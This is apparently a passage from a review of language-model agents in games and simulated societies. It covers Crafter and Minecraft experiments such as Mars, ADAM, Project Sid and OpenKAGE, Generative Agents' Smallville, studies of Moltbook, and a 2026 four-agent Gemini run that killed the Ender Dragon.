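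The comparison is limited, however, because Zhu and colleagues tested the agent on the same goals it had practised, so the gain from memory came from rehearsal and may not carry over to new tasks. They also added memory only after the wiki text, so we don't know how far experience would have taken the agent without the wiki. The agent eventually obtained each of 262 Overworld items at least once, a much broader collection than Voyager's, but people had supplied both the list of goals and a reference text.

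### When the rules change

One way to test whether an agent can learn is to make its existing knowledge wrong. *Mars* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2024) did this with Crafter, a simple two-dimensional survival game with a tech tree much like Minecraft's. The player sees a small part of a 64 by 64 grid and can unlock 22 achievements, such as placing a table or collecting a diamond.

The modified worlds differed from the original game in three kinds of rule. In worlds with altered terrain, trees might grow near sand and lava might be harmless. With altered survival rules, cows might attack the player, and eating a zombie might restore health. Altered task dependencies changed what the player gets from each material and what it needs to make things. In one example, mining stone yields diamonds, and the player needs two diamonds to place a table. A program checked that every achievement remained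 possible and that the world held enough materials.

The score combines the success rates of the 22 achievements:

$$S = \exp\left(\frac{1}{22}\sum_{i=1}^{22}\ln(1+s_i)\right)-1$$

Here $s_i$ is the percentage of games in which the agent unlocked achievement $i$. The logarithm gives extra weight to rare achievements. Raising one achievement's success rate from 0% to 1% improves the score as much as raising another's from 49% to 99%.

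Tang and colleagues tested a simplified skill-library agent modelled on Voyager and on JARVIS-1, a later Minecraft agent. The agent ran on a January 2024 version of GPT-4 and played five games in each world to build its library. They compared it with ReAct and with a version that also wrote down the rules it inferred. The last column shows DreamerV3, a reinforcement learner that trained for a million steps in each world and had no knowledge from text.

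| World | Skill library | ReAct | Skill library and written rules | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 8.3% | 8.0% | 13.0% | 14.2% |
| Terrain changed | 11.9% | 7.6% | 11.8% | 13.0% |
| Survival rules changed | 9.7% | 8.0% | 11.0% | 10.8% |
| Task dependencies changed | 1.5% | 4.6% | 6.9% | 12.1% |
| Survival rules and dependencies changed | 1.9% | 1.3% | 2.1% | 15.9% |
| All three changed | 0.2% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 4.0% |

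The skill-library agent coped with odd terrain and hostile cows, but its score fell by 82% when the task dependencies changed. With all three changes combined, it achieved almost nothing.

DreamerV3's scores offer a rough check on whether the changed worlds were simply harder. Its score fell by only 15% when the task dependencies changed, and rose when both the dependencies and the survival rules changed. So an agent with no expectations could learn those two worlds about as well as the normal one, given enough practice. The world with all three changes seems to have been harder for every agent, since DreamerV3 lost more than two thirds of its score there.

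Tang and colleagues also gave ReAct a written list of the rules. This raised its score from 1.3% to 9.2% in the world with changed survival rules and dependencies, and from 8.0% to 11.6% in the normal world. GPT-4 could therefore play by unfamiliar rules fairly well once it had the list, and its main difficulty was discovering the rules itself.

The skill library did not solve that problem and may have made it worse. When dependencies were changed, the agent with a library scored 1.5%, while ReAct, which had none, scored 4.6%. Tang and colleagues suggest that ReAct adapted better because it reasoned one step at a time, while the library agent committed to longer plans. They also point out that the library kept only successful sequences. A record of what worked doesn't explain why something else failed, and much of what an agent can learn in an unfamiliar world comes from its failures. Voyager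 also listed failed tasks by name but did not record why they failed.

Writing down suspected rules after each sub-goal raised the agent's score with changed dependencies to 6.9%, but it still discovered only about 28% of the true rules. *WALL-E 2.0* (2025) describes a later agent for the same worlds that checks each planned action against a model of the game's rules before carrying it out.

### Discovering recipes by experiment

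Yu and Lu went further than asking a model to write down rules and had their agent run experiments. ADAM plays Minecraft through the same Mineflayer code as Voyager, but it sees its actions only as letters, so it can't tell from the name that an action will gather wood. It discovers what each action needs as follows:

1. The agent performs the action several times while carrying every kind of item it has found so far, and records which items it gains and loses.
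2. GPT-4 guesses from these records which items the action requires.
3. The agent repeats the action with one of the suspected items missing. If it still gets the result, that item was unnecessary.
4. Once it has tested all the suspects, it adds the confirmed links to a diagram of the tech tree. Newly discovered items give it access to further actions, and the process starts again.

For example, GPT-4 might list a log and a crafting table as requirements for making planks. The agent finds that it can still make planks without the table but not without the log, so it removes the table from the recipe. In this way ADAM reconstructed a tech tree of 32 links with about two errors on average.

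Yu and Lu then altered Minecraft's crafting recipes so that they no longer matched those that would be in a model's training data. ADAM still obtained diamonds, while the comparison agents got no further than raw iron before they reached the step limit.

In the ordinary game, ADAM's lack of prior knowledge slowed it at first. It took 23 steps to make a wooden tool and 53 to make an iron one, while Voyager took 8 and 27. But ADAM got diamonds faster, in an average of 68 steps to Voyager's 113, and succeeded in all three runs. Yu and Lu highlight a 2.2-fold speed-up for diamonds, but that was for a version of ADAM that ran its experiments in parallel. Without parallel experiments, ADAM was only slightly faster than the version of Voyager that had diamonds in its curriculum, which took 75 steps.

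A smaller experiment in *ADAM* separates knowledge from reasoning. Yu and Lu tried different language models as the guesser in step 2 and counted how often the agent ended up with the correct links. In the normal game, Llama-2-70B, an open model from Meta, succeeded in 23 of 35 cases, and in 27 after extra training on questions and answers about Minecraft. The training didn't help when the recipes were altered, as the trained model succeeded in 15 cases and the untrained one in 16. GPT-4 succeeded in all 35 cases in both games. A model that reasons well enough doesn't need correct knowledge of the recipes if it has good data from experiments.

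ADAM's experiments relied on restarting the game with any items the agent had already discovered placed in its inventory, which players can't do. This made it easy to test one ingredient at a time. People had also written all 41 of ADAM's actions in advance, so it learned which actions depend on which items but never had to learn how to mine or smelt. Voyager at least wrote its own programs on top of the routines it was given.

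### Unfamiliar games in 2026

The models in these experiments date from 2023 and early 2024. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a more recent test of whether language models can learn rules they have not read about. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) explains that the games come without instructions. A player has to find out what each action does, infer the goal from occasional feedback and plan how to reach it.

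The foundation first published a preview with six games, three of them private. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes eight to ten levels per game, each introducing new mechanics. Agents were ranked by the number of levels they completed, with the number of actions as a tiebreaker. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes a planned full version with hundreds of new environments and a score comparing how efficiently people and AI systems learn.

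The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), described the full version, released in March 2026, as the only general test of AI agents not yet saturated, meaning that the best systems still had plenty of room to improve. In July, Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders of OpenAI published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, a post cited in *DiG-bench* (2026), a paper about discovery in games. A result on these games therefore depends on the set-up as well as the model.

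Models probably don't succeed at these games by recalling the rules, because the games are new and nobody tells the model how they work. Newer models may still benefit from practicing similar games during training. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that earlier versions of the benchmark became vulnerable as developers tailored training data to them, and says that its designers chose unfamiliar environments for this reason. But even if such practice raises scores, a model that has become good at exploring new games has learned something more general than a list of recipes.

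## What did the simulated civilizations show?

Voyager played alone, so its results don't show whether agents in a group would divide work or keep to shared rules. Altera tried to find out with Project Sid in 2024. A year earlier, "Generative Agents" had described a similar experiment with 25 characters in a simple two-dimensional town.

### A party in Smallville

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated town called Smallville, with houses, shops, a college and a cafe. GPT-3.5 generated each character's actions and speech. The researchers wrote a paragraph about each character's job, family and acquaintances, and the scaffold split it into separate memories that the character started with.

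From then on, the scaffold recorded whatever a character did or noticed as a dated sentence. The list soon became too long for a prompt, so the scaffold gave every memory a score and passed on only the highest:

$$\text{score} = \text{recency} + \text{importance} + \text{relevance}$$

Each term is scaled to between 0 and 1. Recency falls by 0.5% for every game hour since the character last used the memory. For importance, GPT-3.5 rated each new memory from 1 to 10, giving a 2 to cleaning a room and an 8 to asking someone on a date. Relevance measures how similar the memory's embedding is to that of the current situation, much as Voyager searched for skills.

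Two further steps made the characters more consistent. The first was reflection. Two or three times a game day, GPT-3.5 read a character's latest 100 memories, wrote three questions that the memories might answer, and stored its conclusions as new memories. Without reflection, a student called Klaus chose to spend an hour with the neighbour he met most often, although they only ever passed each other, but with it he chose Maria, who shared his interest in research.

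In the second step, GPT-3.5 wrote a rough plan for the day and broke it into pieces of 5 to 15 minutes. When it chose each action without a plan, it had Klaus eat lunch at 12:00, 12:30 and 1:00.

In the best-known episode, news of a Valentine's Day party spread by word of mouth. The researchers gave a cafe worker called Isabella the intention to hold the party and gave Maria a crush on Klaus. Without further instructions, Isabella invited people she met, and Maria helped her decorate and asked Klaus to come.

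After two game days, 13 of the 25 characters knew about the party, including Isabella. Park and colleagues traced each character's knowledge to a conversation in its memory, so none had made it up. Of the 12 besides Isabella, five came, three had conflicting plans, and four expressed interest but never planned to go. Over the same two days, the number of pairs of characters who knew each other rose from about 50 to 222, out of a possible 300.

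This was one run with no comparison group. News may also have spread easily because the characters were so agreeable. Park and colleagues attribute that agreeableness to GPT-3.5's training to follow instructions. Isabella rarely turned down a suggestion for her party, even a Shakespeare reading or a professional networking event, and she later said she was interested in literature.

Park and colleagues had 100 people watch a replay of a character's life and then rank five sets of interview answers by believability. The ratings below come from TrueSkill, a system for ranking players of online games.

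| Source of the answers | Rating |
|---|---|
| Full system | 29.9 |
| No reflection | 26.9 |
| No reflection or planning | 25.6 |
| Person writing in character | 23.0 |
| No memory, reflection or planning | 21.2 |

The people who wrote in character were paid crowdworkers, and Park and colleagues describe them as a basic standard, not the best a person could do. The ranking shows that memory, reflection and planning each made the answers more convincing. It doesn't measure whether the town achieved anything, and Park and colleagues didn't claim otherwise. They compared their agents to Disney characters, which seem alive but have no will of their own.

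### Ten modules and a controller

In Smallville, the language model also decided what an action did to an object, such as whether a coffee machine was now brewing. In Minecraft, the game's own rules decide this, so an agent that is wrong about its situation gets stuck. *Project Sid* gives the example of an agent that has no food but answers "a bagel" when asked what it is eating. That answer goes into its later prompts, which then suggest that it doesn't need to find food.

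Mismatches between what an agent says and what it does cause more trouble in groups, because other agents act on what it says. Suppose Bob asks Abby for a pickaxe. One call to the language model generates her reply, "Sure thing!", while a separate call selects her next action and sends her off exploring. Bob then tries to mine, wrongly assuming he has the pickaxe.

Altera designed an agent architecture called PIANO (Parallel Information Aggregation via Neural Orchestration). It has ten modules, including memory, goal setting, social awareness, talking and carrying out skills. They run at the same time and read from and write to a shared record of the agent's state. Reflexes use small, fast neural networks while slower modules work out goals, so an agent can react to a threat before it finishes planning.

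Running modules in parallel is also what lets Abby say one thing and do another. PIANO deals with this in three steps:

1. A bottleneck selects part of the agent's state, so that the next module isn't flooded with detail.
2. A module called the cognitive controller reads this selection and makes one high-level decision.
3. The controller sends the decision to the other modules, including the one that writes speech.

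Abby's reply should then depend on whether the controller has decided to hand over the pickaxe. The designers choose what information gets through the bottleneck. Altera notes that it can make agents very sociable by always letting social information through, so an agent's sociability depends partly on that choice.

None of the experiments removed the controller. Even the simplified agents that Altera used for comparison kept it, along with memory and the ability to carry out skills. The results therefore don't show how much the controller reduced mismatches between speech and action.

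### What the agents collected

The experiments varied a great deal in size and in how well Altera controlled them:

| Experiment | Agents | Length | Runs | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting items | 25 | 30 minutes | 5 | Agents with modules removed |
| Collecting items for longer | 49 | 4 hours | Repeated, number not given | Nothing |
| Forming relationships | 50 | 4 hours | Not given | Agents without social modules |
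| Taking on roles | 30 | 20 minutes | 3 per condition | Agents without social awareness |
| Voting on taxes | 29 | 20 minutes | 4 per condition | A fixed constitution; simplified agents |
| Spreading memes and a religion | 500 | 2.5 hours | 1 | Nothing |

In the first experiment, Altera told 25 agents to explore and gather items. They started with nothing and too far apart to meet. After 30 minutes, they had found an average of 17 different items each. Some had fewer than five, mostly because of where they started, and the best had 30 to 40. Agents found fewer different items without the module that compares an action's expected result with its actual one.

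In the longer experiment, which ran for four hours, 49 agents together found about 320 different items, roughly a third of those in the game by Altera's count. They had diamonds within about half an hour, but the group had mostly stopped finding new items before the experiment ended.

The figure of 320 counts every distinct item that at least one agent obtained. Altera ran this experiment under the same conditions as the first, so the agents presumably still couldn't meet. If so, the total combines what 49 agents found alone, starting in different landscapes, and doesn't show what they could achieve as a society.

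The results also depended on the base model. Altera reached them with GPT-4o, then OpenAI's newest general model, but not with older models. Altera's best agents found more items than Voyager, but Altera warns against comparing the two directly. Voyager played under easier conditions, and its makers measured progress in prompting iterations rather than minutes.

### Roles in a village

Before looking at whole villages, Altera tested whether agents could tell how others felt about them. In one test, a chef had limited food to share among four hungry characters. Across six runs, he gave more to those he believed valued him.

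Altera then put 50 agents with different personalities in one world and let them choose whom to talk to. After four hours, it compared how much other agents liked each agent with how likeable that agent's written personality was. Among agents that at least five others knew, the correlation was 0.81 with the social modules and 0.62 without them. The gap almost disappears, at 0.65 against 0.61, when the comparison includes agents that only one other knew.

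The modules more clearly affected how strong the opinions were. An extra point of likeability in an agent's description raised others' opinion of it by 0.37 points with the modules and 0.16 without them. A language model scored both the descriptions and the opinions, so the experiment mostly shows that a personality written into a prompt comes through in conversation.

The experiment on roles is more interesting because all 30 agents had the same personality. Altera's prompts described them as independent and open about what they were doing. The prompts also included the locations of farmland, a pasture, a forest and a cave with ores, and the shared goal of surviving and creating an efficient village. Every 5 to 10 seconds, the language model received a summary of what the others were doing and generated a subgoal for the agent. Altera listed no jobs in the prompt, but it instructed the agents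 not to become builders and to keep their current subgoal until they had accomplished it.

The agents became farmers, miners, guards, explorers and blacksmiths, and took other roles too. Without the social awareness module, they mostly ended up with the same roles as each other and kept changing them. This is good evidence that the agents took different jobs because they knew what the others were doing. Nobody had assigned the jobs, so the experiment passes at least part of the test for dividing work.

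The agents stuck to their roles, but this is less impressive because the prompt told them to. Some of the role names also overstate what the agents did. Altera had GPT-4o name each agent's role from five consecutive subgoals. One "engineer" kept repeating the goal of creating an automated farm, although the prompt ruled out building. Altera acknowledges that this agent could equally count as a farmer.

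The agents' actions are stronger evidence. Farmers gathered seeds, fishers crafted rods and boats, and guards made fences. Agents in other roles rarely did most of these things. When Altera changed the shared goal to a military society, some agents became scouts and strategists. In an artistic village, some became curators and collectors. In both cases, the prompt had already named the kind of society, and the agents filled in the details.

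Altera did not measure whether the division of work made a village more productive. In a press release, the investment company Prosus (2025), which had just led a funding round for Altera's business, claimed that Sid's 1,000 agents worked together "to complete tasks more effectively than they could individually". *Project Sid* contains no experiment that compares agents working together with agents working alone.

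### A vote on taxes

For the tax experiment, Altera wrote a constitution with a 20% tax and set up an election. The group consisted of 25 citizens, three "influencers" who campaigned for or against taxes, and an election manager. Each run followed a fixed timetable:

1. Every two minutes, the citizens receive a signal and have 20 seconds to put part of their inventory in a community chest.
2. After five minutes, citizens and influencers comment on the constitution.
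3. After six minutes, the election manager turns the comments into proposed amendments.
4. After seven minutes, the citizens vote on each one.
5. After ten minutes, every agent receives the revised constitution, and five more rounds of tax follow.

Citizens initially paid about 20% in tax, as the constitution required. In one run with anti-tax influencers, a vote lowered the rate to 5–10%, and the average payment fell to 9%. With pro-tax influencers, payments rose.

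Altera ran two kinds of control. In one, it kept the constitution fixed whatever the agents wanted, and payments stayed the same. The change in the written law, rather than talk alone, therefore changed what citizens paid. In the other, which used the simplified agents, payments rose after the change whichever side the influencers were on. This is the best-controlled experiment in *Project Sid*, and it shows fairly clearly that three influencers could sway a vote and that citizens then followed the new rule.

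The prompts explain much of the outcome, though. Altera told the anti-tax influencers that the rate should be "around 5-10%", the same range that ended up in the constitution. Influencers could comment on the constitution, so that figure could reach the election manager without any citizen repeating it. In the prompt for comments, Altera asked every agent what should change. In the voting prompt, it told citizens to look at the proposals "and vote for them", although they could answer yes, no or abstain. Altera also ran no elections without influencers, so we don't know what the citizens would have done by themselves.

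Citizens paid the tax even though no one enforced it. Altera left out police because they would have been complicated to build. People in such a society might start to cheat once they noticed that nothing happened to those who didn't pay. The agents probably paid because their base model is trained to follow instructions, and the constitution was among the instructions in the prompt.

### Pranks and Pastafarians

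The largest experiment had 500 agents, about 200 of them in six towns and the rest in the countryside. Altera also ran worlds with more than 1,000 agents, the number that made the project famous, but its server couldn't keep up and agents sometimes stopped responding. The published results on culture therefore come from a single 500-agent run.

A language model generated most of the personalities. One agent, Nona, was laid-back and avoided work. She began with 16 diamonds and 10 iron ingots, so the tech tree hardly mattered for her.

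Altera used prompts to give 20 agents in the town of Meadowbrook a faith in Pastafarianism, a real-world parody religion that worships a Flying Spaghetti Monster. It also told these agents that they could not help inviting others to join and had a talent for presenting the faith in terms of other people's interests.

Altera counted another agent as a direct convert once it used the term "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster", and as an indirect convert if it mentioned only pasta or spaghetti. The number of converts rose throughout the run, and the religion reached other towns as priests and converts travelled.

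These counts could only go up, because Altera's method couldn't record a convert leaving the faith. An agent that asked a priest what a Pastafarian was, or made fun of the idea, would also have counted as converted. The experiment shows that words spread through conversation between agents that travel, but not that any agent believed anything or behaved differently afterwards.

The memes were less scripted. Altera used a language model to summarise the agents' goals, picked out topics such as dancing, meditation and the environment, and counted how often they came up. Agents in the countryside produced fewer memes each than agents in towns, which fits the idea that memes spread through contact. Preferences also varied by town, with Woodhaven favouring environmental themes and Clearwater favouring pranks.

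Altera concludes that each society developed its own culture. But there was only one run, and only 33 agents started in each town, so a few strong personalities could have produced the same differences. Woodhaven's interest in nature could also have come from the agents' starting memories, which all placed the town in a forest.

The full list of 13 topics includes talent shows, volunteer programmes, vintage fashion and meditation circles. None of these helps anyone survive in Minecraft. They look like the activities a language model would include when describing a friendly human community. Alongside these cultural topics, the list includes a malfunction called "Oak Log Crafting Syndrome", the agents' tendency to get stuck on one material.

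### Was it a civilization?

Altera defines a civilization as an advanced society with specialised roles, organised government, and progress in areas such as science, art and commerce. Its experiments covered roles and government. They did not measure scientific or commercial progress, and their evidence of art was little more than flower-picking by agents labelled as artists. The agents amended a constitution, but Altera had written the original and designed the amendment process.

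The bigger gap is that the agents had no way to build on each other's abilities. Human societies advance partly because people teach each other and pass what they know to their children. Sid's agents could share news and opinions by talking, but Altera doesn't describe a shared skill library or any other way for an agent to teach the others a new procedure. OpenKAGE, a later Minecraft system, does let agents share skills. Sid's experiments on roles and taxes also lasted only 20 minutes, which left little time for anything to accumulate.

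Altera acknowledges a related limitation. Because the base model learned from human writing, the agents cannot show how a society would invent democracy, money or language from nothing. GPT-4o's training data included elections and taxes, just as GPT-4's included iron pickaxes. For pickaxes, researchers could change the recipes and see whether an agent still succeeded. A comparable test here might give agents no constitution and a problem that no familiar institution solves.

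The agents also could not see and had poor spatial reasoning, which made it hard for them to build anything together. They lacked strong drives of their own, such as survival, curiosity or community, which Altera considers necessary for a society to develop. The Slashdot reader who doubted that the religion had any real cause or effect was making much the same point. The religion came from a few lines in the priests' prompts, and the only effect Altera measured was more talk about pasta.

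### Teamwork after Project Sid

Later researchers mostly gave agents smaller tasks with results that were easier to check. *Collaborating Action by Action* (2025) introduced MINDcraft, software that lets agents write code, hold conversations, and play Minecraft with people or each other. Its benchmark, MineCollab, consists of crafting, cooking, and construction tasks that agents have to complete together, and a crafted item or finished building is a much clearer result than a role name or a convert.

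The best agents of the time struggled with these tasks, both in reasoning about the physical world and in telling each other what they needed to know. This makes Sid's lively conversations weaker evidence of effective cooperation, because agents can spread a joke or repeat a campaign slogan without being able to explain to a partner who should fetch which ingredient.

A later benchmark, *Multi-agent Framework for Time-Sensitive Complementary Collaboration in Minecraft* (2026), tests whether agents can combine different contributions when timing matters. The four Gemini agents that killed the dragon show that a small team can now cooperate on a very long task.

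Altera moved its agents from Minecraft to ordinary computers at the end of 2024 and took the name Fundamental Research Labs. By the funding announcement in August 2025, it had released Fairies, an agent that automates tasks on a user's desktop, and Shortcut, an agent for Excel spreadsheets. Prosus reported that managers preferred Shortcut's work to that of first-year analysts in 89% of blind comparisons, though Prosus is an investor with an interest in the product.

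Fundamental Research Labs has since combined Shortcut with a "digital analyst" called Sho, which follows a list of companies and writes research for investors. Sho needs a person's approval for consequential work. The chief executive, Robert Yang, said in 2025 that the company was still learning from how people build relationships and civilizations. But the company sells help with professional work, and its customers can check the spreadsheets.

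### Moltbook

In January 2026, AI agents got a much larger place to interact with Moltbook, a social network modelled on Reddit. Agents post, comment and vote through a programming interface, without a simulated world, while people mostly watch. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) analysed more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents, a far larger population than Project Sid's.

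In aggregate, Moltbook resembles a human social network. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* found many statistical patterns seen in human communities. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) found that short chains of contacts connect agents across the network, as they do among people. But the second paper also cast doubt on whether the posting was meaningfully social. Either the agents were superficially imitating human behaviour online, without sustained exchanges, or any social life they had was very different from ours.

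*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) uses a stricter test, counting agents as socialised only if prolonged contact with other agents changes their behaviour beyond any drift that would have happened anyway. If this were happening across Moltbook, the network should gradually settle on shared views and stable leaders. The study found that Moltbook developed very differently from human societies.

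Some of the evidence is more positive. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they posted more after receiving many upvotes. They also adopted the customs of particular communities and objected when others broke them. This is stronger evidence than anything in Project Sid that agents respond to one another's approval. However, the longer the agents interacted, the less their posts matched their declared personas. They became less distinct instead of specialising, as people in groups tend to do.

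*Form Without Function* (2026) is more sceptical, reporting that votes carry little information, agents almost never return each other's attention, and there is hardly any real argument. The two studies can be reconciled, because an agent can post more after a burst of upvotes even if other agents vote without much thought. *MoltNet* also found that hostile posts drew hostile replies, but agents usually withdrew before a quarrel could grow.

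*Form Without Function* also comes closest to explaining where the behaviour came from. Hard limits in the agents' instructions changed their behaviour overnight, but the agents largely ignored softer advice. The amount of posting, commenting, spam and upvoting shifted with the instructions. The agents' flattering tone, similar vocabulary and similar identities did not, so the study attributes those to the underlying models. If so, little of the behaviour came from a culture that the agents developed among themselves.

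It is also hard to tell who was behind a given Moltbook post. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), a study of human influence on the network, cites a report that an exposed database let anyone take control of any agent on the site. A striking post might have come from an agent acting alone, from an owner who told it what to write, or from a stranger who had taken it over. Altera published its prompts, so anyone can trace Sid's religion back to 20 priests in Meadowbrook. For most Moltbook agents, the owners have the instructions, and researchers have to infer human influence from the posts.

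## How do the Minecraft agents of 2026 compare with Voyager?

Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4 a curriculum, a critic, a skill library and a set of ready-made routines, but Voyager still made a diamond tool in only one of three main runs. By 2026, a team of agents could kill the Ender Dragon with none of these as separate parts. In other experiments that year, agents with stored knowledge still did better than agents without it, though less consistently than the Voyager results suggested.

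### Four agents and a one-paragraph goal

DreamerV3, the reinforcement learning agent that learned to collect diamonds from scratch, needed about nine days of continuous play to find one. In a Scientific American article on that result, Jeff Clune, who had worked on VPT, named killing the dragon as an even bigger target for AI. Faldor and colleagues reported a kill in October 2026.

Each of the four players was a copy of the same general-purpose coding agent, running on Gemini 4 Argon. It had the tools it would use for software work, including a shell, file editing, web search and a memory that was partly private and partly shared with the team. Like Voyager, it played by writing JavaScript programs for Mineflayer. The median program ran for 33.5 seconds. Each player had a program running about 40% of the time and spent the rest reading results, thinking and writing the next program.

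One paragraph of the instructions was about the game. It gave the objective, allowed any means within the rules of survival mode, and left the agents to decide how to share the work. The other instructions, which were the same for any environment, were to check the result of each action, build their own tools when manual actions were too slow or unreliable, and record lessons in memory.

A fifth agent, the Observer, never played. It checked the players' claims against the game's records and looked for cheating, but found none. The programs the players ran in the game made no network requests, and the players mentioned no web source in chat. That doesn't quite rule out a web search outside those programs.

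### The run

Ten minutes into the game, the player janesick proposed a division of labour in chat. Another player, auratian, replied with a different plan within a minute, and the team soon settled on roles. The player gyldenia looked for food, beds and flint, while bulicame went underground for diamonds, janesick smelted iron and made tools, and auratian prepared the portal to the Nether. Within two hours, the team had iron tools, diamonds and a working portal.

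Collecting the materials for twelve Eyes of Ender took much longer. To get pearls, three players built shelters two blocks high in a Nether forest. An Enderman teleports towards a player who looks at it, but it is nearly three blocks tall and can't fit inside. The team had 15 pearls after five and a half hours. Bringing back blaze powder took more than six hours, partly because janesick burned to death while carrying twelve portions of it. A fireball from a Ghast, a flying monster, also destroyed a pile of dropped items. After that loss, auratian posted a rule for the team, and janesick added the cause and a fix two minutes later.

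The agents then had to find the stronghold. Two eyes thrown from different places give two lines that cross near it. In janesick's program, each line had a starting point $p$ and a direction $u$, which the program measured by recording the eye's position every 50 milliseconds. It then solved for the distances $t_1$ and $t_2$ at which the lines meet:

$$p_1 + t_1u_1 = p_2 + t_2u_2$$

The answer was 1.3 km from the team's village and only 43 metres from the actual portal room.

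On the way there, auratian drowned while carrying all twelve eyes. Dropped items disappear after a few minutes, so two players sent bulicame the exact location and the deadline, and bulicame picked up the eyes with two and a half minutes left. The portal to the End was open after 13 hours and 17 minutes.

The fight took up the second half of the run, and the dragon killed players 69 times. Between attempts, the agents read the dragon's internal state through Mineflayer and wrote rules, such as to approach only while it was perched. When the dragon got stuck, all four players jumped into the void so that the empty End would unload and the dragon would reset.

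About 21 hours in, auratian pointed out that the crystals on the pillars kept healing the dragon. It also worked out that an agent without a pickaxe could climb a pillar by stacking dirt beside it, punch the crystal and dig back down. The team destroyed all ten crystals over the next 4 hours and 40 minutes, including six by gyldenia. The dragon died 39 minutes after the last crystal was destroyed, when bulicame had 2.5 of its 20 health points left.

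The crystals are one of the best-known parts of this fight, and Gemini 4 Argon's training data presumably mentioned them many times. Even so, the team spent more than seven hours in the End before making a plan to destroy them. Human players also use low shelters, paired throws and jumps into the void, so the agents probably recalled these tricks instead of inventing them. They still had to write programs that carried out the tricks and notice when a program had failed.

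By the time of the win, the four players had processed about 1.35 billion tokens (pieces of text) as input and generated 16 million. This comes to about $520 at the model's introductory list price, or $1,040 at the standard price.

### What was left of Voyager

| Part of Voyager's set-up | Counterpart in the Gemini team |
|---|---|
| Broad goal of discovering diverse things | Single goal of killing the dragon |
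| Automatic curriculum | None; the agents planned their own steps |
| Supplied routines such as `mineBlock` | None beyond Mineflayer and its route-finding add-on |
| Searchable skill library | None; the agents kept 42 helper functions and shared notes |
| Separate critic | None; a general instruction told the agents to verify results |
| Inventory kept after death | Inventory dropped where the player died |

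Voyager's scaffold saved a program after every success, whereas the Gemini agents decided for themselves what to keep. Their 42 helper functions include one that counts items and one that keeps a player afloat in water. A counter that stops code still running from an earlier program appears in 1,519 of the 2,783 programs.

The agents also shared what they learned. Nineteen minutes in, gyldenia told the others about a quirk in Mineflayer's crafting command and how to work around it. All four agents later used a helper function containing this workaround, in a total of 655 programs. Several of these helpers deal with the awkwardness of controlling a player through code, which comes up in almost every task.

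Here the agents were partly following their general instructions, which asked for reusable tools and shared notes but not for any particular tool. Faldor and colleagues did not run a team without helper functions, so we can't tell how much the functions helped.

Each player on the team also made far more attempts than Voyager, running about 700 programs on average, compared with 160 prompting iterations in one of Voyager's main runs. Of the team's programs, 22% ended in an error. The players died 605 times in total, or about once every 11 minutes each. They could keep playing because a dead player in Minecraft comes back and loses only time and items.

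### What one run can show

Faldor and colleagues report only the first run they launched. They did not select it from many attempts, but a single run cannot show how often the agents would succeed. The agents played on the Easy setting, where monsters do less damage and hunger cannot kill a player. Mineflayer also let them see through rock and read the dragon's internal state.

The run doesn't test open-ended learning either, because the researchers set the goal and Gemini 4 Argon already knew a great deal about Minecraft. It does test whether agents can turn that knowledge into thousands of working programs and keep to one plan for more than a day, which is longer than any of Voyager's experiments required.

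Whether this was the first time AI finished Minecraft depends on how much help one allows. Faldor and colleagues mention two earlier projects by hobbyists:

| | Gemini team | AI Bengineering | Malde |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Four coding agents | One Claude Opus 5 agent | A planner and a model that selects actions |
| Tools | Standard Mineflayer | 37 high-level Minecraft tools | Not described |
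| Difficulty | Easy | Normal | Peaceful |
| World | Random | Not described | Fixed, known to speedrunners |

AI Bengineering dates its dragon kill to 15 September 2026, about a month before the Gemini paper, so the Gemini team can't claim the first dragon kill by a language-model agent. The Claude agent also did it alone and on a harder setting. Faldor and colleagues claim only that, to their knowledge, nobody had done it before with just the standard Mineflayer library, no world scouted in advance and no game-specific tools written by people. That fits what they report about the other two projects, but the comparison is their own.

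### Agents that share what they learn

Controlled comparisons came from Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenKAGE*. OpenKAGE is a system in which several agents play in separate Minecraft worlds and share what they learn. It has no curriculum module. The prompt gives each agent three broad directions (survive, explore and build), and the agent sets its own goal every game day:

1. In the morning, the agent chooses a goal and lists the steps towards it. The scaffold searches the stored knowledge for anything relevant.
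2. During the day, the agent writes JavaScript programs from basic Mineflayer commands and any stored skills.
3. At the end of the day, the game pauses and the base model reviews what happened. It saves private memories, such as the location of a camp, and writes general lessons that could help another agent. It also turns programs that worked into skills.
4. The other agents can use new skills the next morning. Every two days, the base model merges the group's written lessons into a shared knowledge graph, a network of entries joined by relations such as "requires".

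When an agent searches this graph, the scaffold starts from the entries most similar to the goal and follows links outwards for up to two steps. It chooses links at random, with a weight for each:

$$w = s\,e^{z}$$

Here $z$ measures how relevant the link is to the goal compared with other links from the same entry, and $s$ grows each time an agent retrieves the entry at the other end. Useful lessons therefore become easier to find, but so do popular ones that aren't useful.

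Yuan and colleagues also fixed two weaknesses of Voyager's library. Skills can take inputs such as a quantity or a material, so the agents don't need a new skill for each amount. The scaffold counts how often each skill raises an error, and the agent that wrote a skill can rewrite or withdraw it. After revisions, the share of failed calls fell from 31.3% to 7.3%. Part of that drop would probably have happened anyway, because agents mostly revised skills that had just done unusually badly. A call counts as a success whenever the program finishes without an error, even if it achieves nothing.

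The sharing did work. By day 30, an agent could use about 132 skills and had written about 44 of them itself. More than 60% of skill calls used a skill written by another agent, and these calls failed about as rarely as calls to the agent's own skills. In one run, on day 2, the agent Carol wrote a program for digging a staircase to the surface, and all three agents were using it from day 3.

### Four methods in the same world

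Yuan and colleagues compared OpenKAGE with three other methods. The first was a planner with the same prompts and commands but no skills, and it retained nothing from one day to the next. The other two were Voyager and Echo, which they rebuilt. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduced Echo in *Experience Transfer for Multimodal LLM Agents in Minecraft Game*. It saves its successes and proposes new tasks by analogy with them.

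Each method had ten runs of three agents, and each run lasted 30 game days. All agents started at the same place in the same world, on the Hard setting, and kept their inventory when they died. The base model was DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

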